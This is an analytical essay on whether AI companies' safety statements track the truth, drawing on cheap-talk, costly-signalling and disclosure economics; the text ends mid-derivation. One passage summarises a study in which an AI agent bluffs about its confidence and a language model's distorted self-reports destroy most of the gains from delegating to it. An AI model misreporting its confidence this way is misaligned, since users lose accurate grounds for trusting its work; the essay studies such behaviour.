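# Signaling and truth-tracking in AI companies' safety statements

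## What AI companies say about safety, and what it means for a statement to track the truth

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish a lot about the dangers of those systems. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and others issue policies on when they would hold a model back, test results for the models they release, and warnings about what their next models may be able to do. Governments, customers, investors and the companies' own staff rely on these statements because few of them can examine an unreleased model or sit in on the decision to release it.

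AI companies' safety statements serve different purposes. A company may be reporting a test result, promising how it will behave, inviting rivals to behave the same way, or showing that it belongs among people who take AI risk seriously. One sentence can do several of these at once. To learn from it, an outsider has to work out whether the company would have said something different if the facts had been different, and whether it would keep any promise it made once doing so hurt its business.

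### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability (such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon) at which the company is supposed to strengthen its protections. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write their own at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the texts and finds conditions for halting development in eight of the frameworks. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, OpenAI wrote that it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

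Employees have to apply these policies, and rivals study them. On the page where it logs changes to its framework, Anthropic said in 2024 that its goal was to offer an example other companies might draw on (Anthropic, 2026). Companies may also write a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI did in May 2026 when it published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026).

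A model card, or system card, is a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. Its readers include outside researchers and customers deciding whether to build on the model. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's cards often run to hundreds of pages and take effort it could have spent on commercial advantage. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the company's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain".

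The next day, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to state that it had determined the threshold to be met, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), who noticed the amendment in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, thinks this can be true even though it seems to contradict the card, since the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The wording of the threshold allows this, because Anthropic counts it as met if it observes *or expects* a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Still, someone who had read only one of the two documents would have come away with a rather different picture.

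Anthropic created Risk Reports in February 2026. It publishes them every three to six months, rather than with each model, to assess overall risk and explain its decisions to proceed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as numbered claims, such as that expected harm from known misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) is low. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specifies who can read the reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers over the company, receive each report, at least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a redacted version. Outside evaluators also read parts of the reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then published a second review because it expected Anthropic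 to revise the public text.

Companies also make joint pledges to governments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Companies had made earlier pledges to the White House in 2023. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such a pledge is most obviously addressed to a government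 that might otherwise legislate, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

Executives also publish essays and warnings. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to slow the most advanced AI development and listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. One was to delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. Legislators are the natural audience for such a proposal, but it had other audiences too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)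 reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally.

### The counterfactual test

A statement tracks the truth if it would have been different had the facts it describes been different. A true statement can fail this test. If a company wrote "our models pose low risk" in every report, whatever its tests showed, the statement would be true whenever the risk happened to be low, but readers would learn nothing about the risk from it.

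How much they learn depends on a ratio. Take the chance that the company publishes the sentence when risk really is low, and divide it by the chance that it publishes the same sentence when risk is high. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the reader's prior odds by that number:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(statement | low risk) / P(statement | high risk)

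Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that the risk is low. If the company would publish "low" in 95% of low-risk cases and 90% of high-risk ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 and the reader's confidence should rise to 51%. If it would publish "low" in only 10% of high-risk cases, the ratio is 9.5 and the reader's confidence should rise to about 90%. The published statement is the same in both cases, but the process that produced it differs, which is why so much of the argument about company statements concerns testing procedures, reviewers and incentives.

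A company's safety statements can track some facts and not others, and they cannot track facts the company has not looked at. Anthropic's Risk Reports provide an example. In February 2026 the company rated the risk of its models helping someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as very low. It later discovered that the filters meant to block such help had been off on platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide feedback. The gap lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the company's report, and involved 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it still raised its February rating from very low to low and acknowledged that it had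 not considered those platforms at all.

The February rating did not track whether the filters were on. It would have been "very low" either way, and this could have happened without anyone being dishonest. The August correction did respond to the discovery, and Anthropic also inferred that other undiscovered problems of the same kind were more likely than it had thought.

A signal is a statement or act from which an audience infers something about the sender, such as its type or intentions. A signal can be true, though people often use the word as if it meant something false or hollow. Amodei describes a signal that is probably true. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. The practice may be real and the recruit sincere, but the message is meant to make rivals more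 interested in the practice, and Amodei reports that it nearly always does.

A statement that tracks the facts is also evidence about whoever was willing to make it. The newsletter writer Zvi had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, but describes a change of mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* after reading the August edition. Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it "did not have to disclose", so Zvi came to think moderately better of the company, presuming that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

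### Simulacrum levels

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where AI risk has long been discussed, have a vocabulary for such mixtures that sorts statements into four "simulacrum levels". The name comes from *Simulacra and Simulation*, a book by the French theorist Jean Baudrillard that describes how signs lose their connection to reality in stages. Benjamin Hoffman and Jessica Taylor turned the stages into a model of speech, which Hoffman, writing as Benquo (2020), developed in *Simulacra and Subjectivity*. In his version, people first use words to keep a shared account of the world, such as where the food is. Some then notice that they can manipulate the account. Later, people use words mostly to direct loyalties, and eventually assertions are only moves in a game.

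A commenter on the post illustrated all four levels with the sentence "There's a lion across the river". At level 1, the speaker means that there is a lion. At level 2, the speaker wants people to stay on this side. At level 3, the speaker is siding with the popular crowd, who don't cross rivers. At level 4, the speaker has learned that undecided voters like opposition to crossing. Benquo's own example, a founder's business plan, is closer to AI companies' safety statements. A founder might write a plan to find out whether the company is worth starting, or publicise one they don't intend to follow in order to hide the real one. Another might write one to feel like a proper business, or because venture capitalists expect to see one and nobody minds whether it is true. An AI company could plausibly write a safety framework for any of these four reasons.

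The gap between levels 3 and 4 puzzled several readers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI. He later proposed replacing the ladder with a two-by-two grid. One axis is whether the speaker is guided by the truth of the sentence or by the team it belongs to. The other is whether the speaker follows a rule ("say what is true", "say what my side says") or chooses words for their consequences. A test from LessWrong for each level is to ask what would make the speaker say the opposite.

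| | By rule | By consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | Level 1: describe the world. Reverses on seeing enough contrary evidence. | Level 2: influence what others believe or do. Reverses if people start responding to the statement in the opposite way. |
| **Teams** | Level 3: show membership of one's group. Reverses if the group starts saying the opposite. | Level 4: choose which group to be seen in, for gain. Reverses if the opposite pays better. |

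Kokotajlo classifies a statement by the consideration that did most to produce it, and accepts that real cases are messy. He thinks the pronouncements of governments and large corporations are full of team-level sentences. But the grid has no obvious cell for promises, and safety frameworks consist largely of promises. A promise about next year has no fact to match yet, so it has to be interpreted separately.

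### One sentence, four readings

In an appendix to its framework, Anthropic considers a scenario in which it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It says that it would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and that it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

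Read as a factual claim, the sentence describes a decision procedure that exists inside the company today. Evidence for this reading would include staff comparing Anthropic's models with those of rivals because the clause requires it, planning documents that allow for a delay, and minutes in which someone asks whether the scenario has arrived. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows the policy's main procedures, which might or might not find such evidence. If the clause has no effect outside the published document, the factual reading is false.

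A commitment is a statement that makes a future action more likely by making it more damaging not to take that action. The evidence for a commitment is who could detect a breach and what the consequences would be. Anthropic's employees can report noncompliance anonymously, and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. But Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about competitors is clear, how much delay the situation needs and whether it still has a lead. It can also amend the policy, provided it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this power to amend means "the central principle is trust". On this evidence, the sentence looks like a weak commitment. The best reason to revise that judgment would be a delay that Anthropic took under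 the clause at real expense. The delay to January does not settle the question, because Amodei presented it as a voluntary step towards the proposed legislation.

The coordination reading has better support in the text. A coordination signal is meant to change what other companies do by changing what they expect of the speaker, and Anthropic writes that commitments like this one may help to avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom" if other developers also prioritise safety and show it. Anthropic is more specific in the next row of the same table, where it says that if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. A response from rivals would confirm this reading, for example if they adopted similar conditional clauses or published enough about their safeguards for Anthropic to tell whether its conditions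 apply. If rivals did not respond, the signal would have failed, but Anthropic could still have intended it to influence them.

Finally, the sentence may be a group marker, whose main effect is to show which community the speaker belongs to. People worried about AI risk look for willingness to delay in a company, and a sentence offering it identifies the author as one of them, whether or not the scenario ever arises. This reading would gain support if the wording changed with that community's opinions while the company's conduct stayed the same. Before February 2026, Anthropic's framework contained promises that applied regardless of what rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company recast some of them as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. This counts against the group-marker reading, because a company interested only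 in looking like a member would probably have kept the stronger promises.

### Whether the readings predict anything

A good objection to such readings is that they guess at motives, and the guesses may not be useful. A reviewer of Benquo's post complained that analyses of simulacra tend to give an "imprecise and unverifiable reason" for what someone said, and rarely if ever helped the reviewer predict what speakers or their institutions would do. Another commenter, Dagon, asked for a case in which the four levels predicted better than the simpler theory that public communication is just a mixture of correct beliefs, mistaken beliefs, deliberate signals and accidental ones, but nobody in the thread offered such a case.

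The objection is stronger for companies than for people, because a company's statement may have no single motive behind it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Each of these people may have wanted a given sentence for a different reason.

An outsider does not need to know the motive behind a statement, only what the statement varies with. The four reversal tests check this for the evidence, the audience's reaction, the group's line and the payoff, each of which can be observed from outside at least some of the time. An outsider can apply them by comparing successive versions of a document, what a company tells different audiences in the same week, or what different companies say about the same kind of result. For instance, after several days of new internal evaluations and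 an expert assessment, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That statement changed when the test results did. A reader who wants to know about Astra does not need to settle whether the people who approved the statement also hoped to impress someone.

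This method is limited because the things a statement might vary with tend to change together. Anthropic's August correction followed the evidence, but admitting an old mistake also won the company praise, so we can't tell from the correction alone which of the two mattered. Cases where the facts and the company's interest favor different statements are more useful. A company has reason to call its model safe whether the model is safe or dangerous, so readers can't tell which it is from a close reading of the announcement.

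## When costless statements carry information

A company that profits from calling its model safe can still inform outsiders by saying so, even when the claim costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, it does not bind the speaker, and no third party, such as a court, can verify it. AI companies' documents meet these three conditions to different degrees.

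| | Costless? | Non-binding? | Unverifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive's essay** | Yes, near enough. | Mostly. A call for legislation binds nobody, though an announced delay is awkward to cut short. | Mostly. Outsiders cannot see when a training run starts. |
| **System card** | No, but a false card costs about as much to write as a true one. | Yes. It describes a model and promises little. | Partly. Customers can rerun some tests on a released model, but cannot check the company's judgments. |
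| **Safety framework** | Cheap to publish, sometimes expensive to follow. | Partly. The company can amend it, but staff or reviewers may notice a breach. | Partly. Staff can see whether the company follows it, and most outsiders cannot. |

The effort that goes into a system card, which Amodei has stressed, is weak evidence that its conclusions are right. Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) define cheap talk as communication in which neither side's payoff depends on the message itself, only on the facts and on what the listener does next. By that standard, "we do not think the model met the threshold" is close to cheap talk, even in a long document that took a lot of work, while a test score that customers can reproduce is not.

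### When to believe a claim nobody can check

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the basic idea with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

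Cheap talk can be informative only if senders with different information want different responses. Sobel's slides list this condition and note that it rules out cheap talk about quality, presumably because every seller wants buyers to think the goods are good. An AI company that wanted to release every model, however dangerous, would be in the seller's position, and its unverifiable safety claims would carry no information. Real companies' interests partly overlap with the public's, since they would also suffer from a disaster their model caused and so have some reason to hold such a model back.

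### The Crawford–Sobel game

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in this middle ground. In the standard example, a sender learns a number t between 0 and 1. The receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The receiver wants a to equal t, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed bias b, and each side's loss is the square of the miss:

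receiver's loss = (a − t)²

sender's loss = (a − t − b)²

Let t be how safe a company's new AI model is, and let a be how freely the government allows the company to use it. Both sides want safer models to be used more freely, but the company always wants somewhat more freedom than a fully informed government would grant.

Suppose b is 0.05 and the government believes any number it hears. A company whose model is at 0.40 will report 0.45 and get the treatment it wants. If the government learns to subtract 0.05, the company will report 0.50. No fixed discount removes the company's incentive to exaggerate, so full honesty is not an equilibrium (a situation in which each side does the best it can given what the other does).

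The company may still be able to communicate something. Farrell and Rabin explain that the argument against this assumes a message must have a precise meaning. If the two sides use only a few broad categories, the smallest available exaggeration may be bigger than the company wants. A company with a middling model might like the government to think the model is slightly safer than it is, but not to treat it like the safest models in existence.

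The boundaries between categories follow from one requirement. A company whose model sits exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise companies just to one side of it would switch. On hearing a category, the government does best to choose its midpoint. If the lower category has width w and the upper one width v, the two midpoints lie w/2 below the boundary and v/2 above it. The company's preferred action is b above the boundary, and it must be equally far from both midpoints:

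w/2 + b = v/2 − b, so v = w + 4b

Each category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b, a relation that Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, also derives. With N categories, the widths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and they have to add up to 1:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest of the three categories has width (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15.

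| Category | Range of t | Width | Government's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 to 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 | 5/15 | 3/10 |
| Top | 7/15 to 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 |

Even these three crude messages cut the government's expected squared error from about 0.083 to 0.016, a reduction of roughly 80%. But as b grows, the number of possible categories falls. Even two categories require b < 1/4, so at or above that value the company can't convey any information.

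A "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, exists for every value of b. If the government ignores what companies say, the companies have no reason to speak meaningfully, and if they speak at random, the government is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction when people share a language and have no reason to lie. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

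There is also an argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium. A sender with the worst possible news should be able to confess and have the receiver believe it, because the sender's bias runs in the other direction. Wolitzky explains that, in the example above, only the equilibrium with the most categories leaves that sender with nothing to gain from confessing. (The original proof that these equilibria exist had errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected it and confirmed the theorem.)

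### Why reassurance is less precise than alarm

In the example, the top category, "safe", covers more than half of all possible models and is four times as wide as the lowest, "dangerous". A government that hears "dangerous" therefore knows fairly precisely how safe the model is. One that hears "safe" can rule out the worst models, but can't distinguish a model that barely passed 7/15 from one that is nearly harmless. Companies want to seem safer than they are, so many are willing to call a model safe and few want to falsely call one dangerous.

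Even an exactly worded statement may let a reader infer only something imprecise. If a company says that the annual risk from its model is 0.03% and nobody can check the figure, a sensible reader may learn only that the model falls somewhere in the reassuring range. Similarly, when Anthropic changed its rating of weapons risk from "very low" to "low", the accompanying account of the disabled filters was probably more informative than the new label.

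This result does not depend on lying being costless. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds a cost that rises with the size of the lie, such as the risk of a penalty or the work of falsifying records. Senders with low values of t then reveal their values, but those with high values still cluster on the highest messages, however large the cost. Almost everyone exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it was. Senders with high values cluster because the scale has an upper limit, which leaves them too little room to exaggerate.

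*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) reaches a less bleak result by supposing that senders incur a penalty for departing from a private internal standard, such as an auditor's own risk score. If reports have no upper limit, even a small penalty of this kind can make them almost fully revealing, although with no penalty the game reverts to cheap talk. An AI company might face such a penalty if its staff would object to a public claim that contradicted an internal assessment. But the ratings that companies publish have a highest grade, so Kartik's model is the closer match. Holding a company to its internal score can also carry that score's errors into its public statements.

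### What a reputation for honesty is worth

AI companies publish safety statements every few months, and readers can sometimes compare them with what later comes out. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, so even one with hostile motives may tell the truth for a long time. Eventually it may pay to cash in on the reputation. Roughly, an opportunist lies when

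gain from lying now > value of being believed later

Suppose a company will make five important statements and could gain 1, 2, 4, 20 and 3, respectively, by lying in them. One lie destroys its credibility for good. An opportunistic company will tell the truth three times and lie the fourth time. After the third statement, its record will be the same as an honest company's. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an outsider who examines the record at that point learns nothing about which kind of company it is.

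If a company thinks that its most valuable and most dangerous models are still to come, it has reason to build trust by being truthful now, whether or not it intends to be truthful then. A listener who understands this will be suspicious when those models arrive, so even an honest company will have trouble getting anyone to believe it when that matters most.

The record still has some value, because real companies differ in patience and do not know when their stakes will peak. A company that fears a rival will overtake it, or that badly needs the next round of investment, may exploit its reputation early by lying. So a clean record rules out some of the worst companies, and true statements that hurt the company should count for more than routine ones. Zvi thought better of Anthropic after it disclosed its filter failure, which seems reasonable when predicting disclosures of about that size.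 The disclosure is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would say if the truth meant shelving its main product.

Reputation also works only if the truth comes out, and for rare disasters it may not. If a company puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 5%, a year without one is almost as likely under either figure (99% against 95%), so it does little to expose the error. Ten such years would favor the company's false figure over the true one by about 1.5 to 1. Outsiders can hold a company to account much more easily for claims about test results, security or whether a safeguard was running.

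Outsiders may also not carry out the punishment. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study a decision-maker who deals repeatedly with the only available expert. The decision-maker can threaten never to believe the expert again after a lie. But once a lie has happened, both sides would prefer to start afresh, so the threat isn't credible. Kivinen and Kuzmics find that the decision-maker must compromise, for example by using truthful advice only partly to their own advantage. A regulator in this position might have to treat a company that admits to problems more gently than the facts alone would warrant. Governments can listen to several AI companies and to outside evaluators, so they depend less on any one expert than this decision-maker does. For an unreleased model, however, the company that built it may be nearly the only expert.

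### How well the theory fits AI companies

In the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender knows t exactly. AI companies are often unsure how dangerous their models are, and they decide how thoroughly to investigate. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, studies a sender who must spend resources to get information, where the receiver can't see what the sender chose to learn. In equilibrium, this sender shares everything it learns, because it would not have spent resources on information it meant to withhold. A company could therefore be fully open about its results after choosing not to investigate certain questions.

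In Pei's analysis, the conclusion about reassuring claims can also reverse, depending on the ratio of what information costs the sender to what it is worth to the receiver. With b = 1/20, the original conclusion holds if this ratio is below 0.8. If the ratio is between 1.2 and 2, the categories get narrower towards the top, so the most reassuring claims are the most precise. The sender would still like to extend the top category downward, but that would make the categories more even in size, and even categories cost more to tell apart.

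I would expect the reversal to be uncommon among AI companies.

Pei assumes that the sender initially knows no more than the receiver and has no other use for the information, whereas AI companies run many tests for their own engineering purposes. The reversal is more plausible for expensive studies run mainly to support a public claim, such as a trial comparing novices' laboratory work with and without a model's help.

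Uncertainty also gives dishonest senders an excuse. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task, and the user then decides whether to delegate. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is. If users assumed that agents were honest, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so a dishonest agent could bluff safely. Honest reporting is therefore never an equilibrium in the game. Companies are in a similar position when a reassuring assessment turns out to be wrong, because outsiders can rarely tell an oversight from a deliberate omission.

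Audiences also differ in skill. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) models a financial adviser who does not know how strategically sophisticated the investor is. Kartik describes related work in which some listeners take messages literally, and there too senders inflate their claims. Expert readers can discount the inflation, but it will mislead others. But when Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role, its distorted reports destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. Information missing from the reports accounted for 71% of that loss, and even the most sophisticated user could not recover it.

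The game also simplifies by assuming a single sender. Several people shape a company's statement, and their different biases can help outsiders. Wolitzky shows that two informed senders will both tell the truth if the receiver can respond to any disagreement with an action they both dislike, though he warns that this assumption may be unrealistic. Colleagues can also agree on a text beforehand, so outsiders may see no disagreement.

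Nobody can measure b for a real company, so the exact numbers do not apply to real companies. The general lesson that conflicts of interest make unverifiable claims less informative is better supported, as is the warning about spotless records before the stakes have peaked. It is reasonable to assume by default that reassuring claims are vaguer, though expensive tests may be an exception.

Companies may be able to communicate more than the game implies by comparing risks, because safety has more than one dimension. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who wants to sell one of two goods and doesn't mind which. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent but can credibly say which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company that always wants to seem safe might be believable when it says its model is more worrying for hacking than for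 biology, but only if it doesn't care which risk gets more attention. If one risk would bring stricter regulation, the ranking is as doubtful as any other reassuring claim.

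## Costly signals, verifiable disclosure and the meaning of silence

Outsiders can learn more from a company's statement if a dishonest company would lose more by making it than an honest one would, or if others can check it. An AI company might adopt a safeguard that would be too burdensome for a careless rival to copy, or publish a test result that customers can reproduce. Once outsiders know that a company could publish such a result, they may also learn something from its silence.

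### When a cost separates careful companies from careless ones

Michael Spence worked out the basic condition for a signal to be informative in a 1973 model of the job market. Employers in the model cannot observe applicants' ability directly, but they can see who has a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, a degree can be worth the effort only for able applicants, so employers can use it to tell applicants apart. The degree teaches nothing useful in the model, and it is informative only because able applicants are the ones willing to get it.

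Suppose that being believed to be careful is worth 10 to an AI company, in contracts, recruits and lighter regulation. The company can open its records to outside inspectors. This costs a careful company 4, because its records are in good order, and a careless one 12, because it would have to reorganise its work and answer for whatever the inspectors found. The careful company gains 6 by doing it and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful company does it. In general, a safeguard separates the two if

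cost to a careful company < value of being believed < cost to a careless company

A high cost alone does not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. If a safeguard cost both companies 9, it would be a bigger sacrifice for the careful one, but the careless one would have the same reason to make it.

Costs can also converge over time, for instance if consultants learn to produce the records that inspectors like to see. Say the careful company's cost stays at 4 while the careless company's falls. Assume that half of all companies are careful, that outsiders take any company without the safeguard to be careless, and that the value of trust is proportional to outsiders' confidence, so 60% confidence is worth 6. When the careless company's cost drops to 9, some careless companies will adopt the safeguard. They keep joining until one in nine has adopted it. Outsiders' confidence in adopters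 has then fallen to 90%, so adopting is worth 9, which just covers the cost.

| Cost to a careless company | Careless companies that adopt | Confidence in an adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 100% |
| 9 | 1 in 9 | 90% |
| 6 | 2 in 3 | 60% |
| 4 | All | 50% |

In the last row every company pays 4, and outsiders are no better informed than if nobody had paid anything. No company can stop, because outsiders would then take it for a careless one. (Universal adoption may still be good for safety, since inspections, unlike Spence's degree, can be useful in themselves.)

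A rising reward makes a signal less informative, just as a falling cost does. If being believed became worth 20, two-thirds of the careless companies would pay the signal's cost of 12. So a safeguard that distinguished careful AI companies when the industry was small may not do so once public trust is worth tens of billions of dollars.

### How far an act should move a reader

Real signals rarely separate sincere companies from insincere ones perfectly, so their value as evidence depends on how much more often sincere companies send them. Bayes' rule applies to a company's sincerity as it does to a model's riskiness. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a company is sincere. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would sign a certain pledge, a signature raises the probability of sincerity only to 51%. If 40% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would take some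 expensive step, sincere companies are eight times as likely to take it, and taking it raises the probability to 89%.

Not taking the expensive step is also evidence, but it should lower the probability that a company is sincere only to 39%, because most sincere companies don't take it either. Refusing the pledge lowers the probability further, to 33%, because only 5% of sincere companies refuse it, against 10% of insincere ones. Refusing an easy pledge is therefore more informative than signing it, which reveals very little because most companies sign.

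The weak point in this calculation is the 5% figure, which nobody can measure. If 20% of insincere companies would take the expensive step for the publicity, belief should rise only to 67%. At the 5% rate, two independent steps would raise belief to 98%, but if both came from one publicity campaign, the second would add almost nothing.

### Four ways to pay

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), a paper on threats between states, sorts the costs of signals into four categories, based on when the sender incurs them and whether the total depends on the sender keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same categories to AI.

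| Mechanism | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, with some of the money coming back if it keeps its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

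Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask which of these could work when the stakes are extremely high. They consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles that have close parallels for companies. The "power shift" problem is that consequences serious enough to deter a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country far more powerful. The "type shift" problem is that intentions can change, because new people take over or the same people start to want different things.

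Sunk costs are poor signals of peaceful intent in their analysis. A country that means to exploit its advantage wants to look harmless at least as much as a peaceful one does, so it will pay too, and the money already spent gives it no reason to behave well. Similarly, a company's testing facility shows that the company could afford one, but the money is gone whether or not the company acts on an unwelcome test result.

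Installment costs have the same defect, and Quek adds that a sender can sometimes stop paying them. The Georgetown researchers' example from industry is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up revenue in the meantime. Amodei has said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Delaying a release is still expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), argues that every week matters because AI companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release.

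But delaying a release by a week costs a sincere company as much revenue as an insincere one. The delay costs less if the product isn't ready or wouldn't sell well, so before taking it as a sign of caution, an outsider would want to know that the company had something to release.

Tying hands works only if somebody will punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and an AI company's customers may be just as forgiving if the broken promise gets them a better model. The fear of losing trust, like the fear of losing a reputation for honesty, no longer stops a company from breaking a promise once the more capable model it would gain is worth more than the trust it would lose.

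With reducible costs, a company gives something up at the start and recovers it by keeping its commitment. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. An AI company could do the same with money. The penalty would then not depend on customers' anger, though somebody would still have to judge whether the company had kept its word. The deposit would also have to exceed the gain from breaking the promise, even if that gain grew later. Patell and Guest count this among the more promising mechanisms but admit that it has little precedent.

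Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost, in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that its signal involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible for all four kinds. A cost of 2 did so only when X had already incurred it and would recover it by following through.

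That is a little odd, because tying hands also made X worse off by 2 if it backed down. The only difference was that X would lose the 2 after backing down, whereas with the refundable payment it handed over the 2 first and recovered it by not backing down. Perhaps participants trusted a payment already made more than a future penalty. If people read company statements the same way, a small refundable deposit might reassure them more than it should.

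### When silence is bad news

A company that can't send an effective costly signal may be able to show its evidence instead. A verifiable disclosure is a statement that the sender may withhold but can't falsify, because others can check it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that the option to make such disclosures can force nearly every sender to disclose.

Suppose each company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and can prove the figure for free. Outsiders first guess that a silent company scores the average, 50, so every company above 50 does better by publishing. Once those companies have published, a silent company must be between 0 and 50, so outsiders guess 25, and every company above 25 publishes. In this process, which economists call unraveling, the guess drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until every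 company except the very worst gains by publishing.

Cheap talk gives no such result, since a company at 10 can announce 90 as easily as any other company. In the disclosure game, the better companies disclose to set themselves apart as long as outsiders assume the worst about any company that stays quiet, even if companies are not honest and do not fear for their reputations.

### Why companies stay silent anyway

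Unraveling needs disclosure to be free, and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when it isn't. Let publishing cost 10 on the same scale. If every company below some value x stays silent, outsiders value a silent company at x/2. A company exactly at x must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet:

x − 10 = x/2, so x = 20

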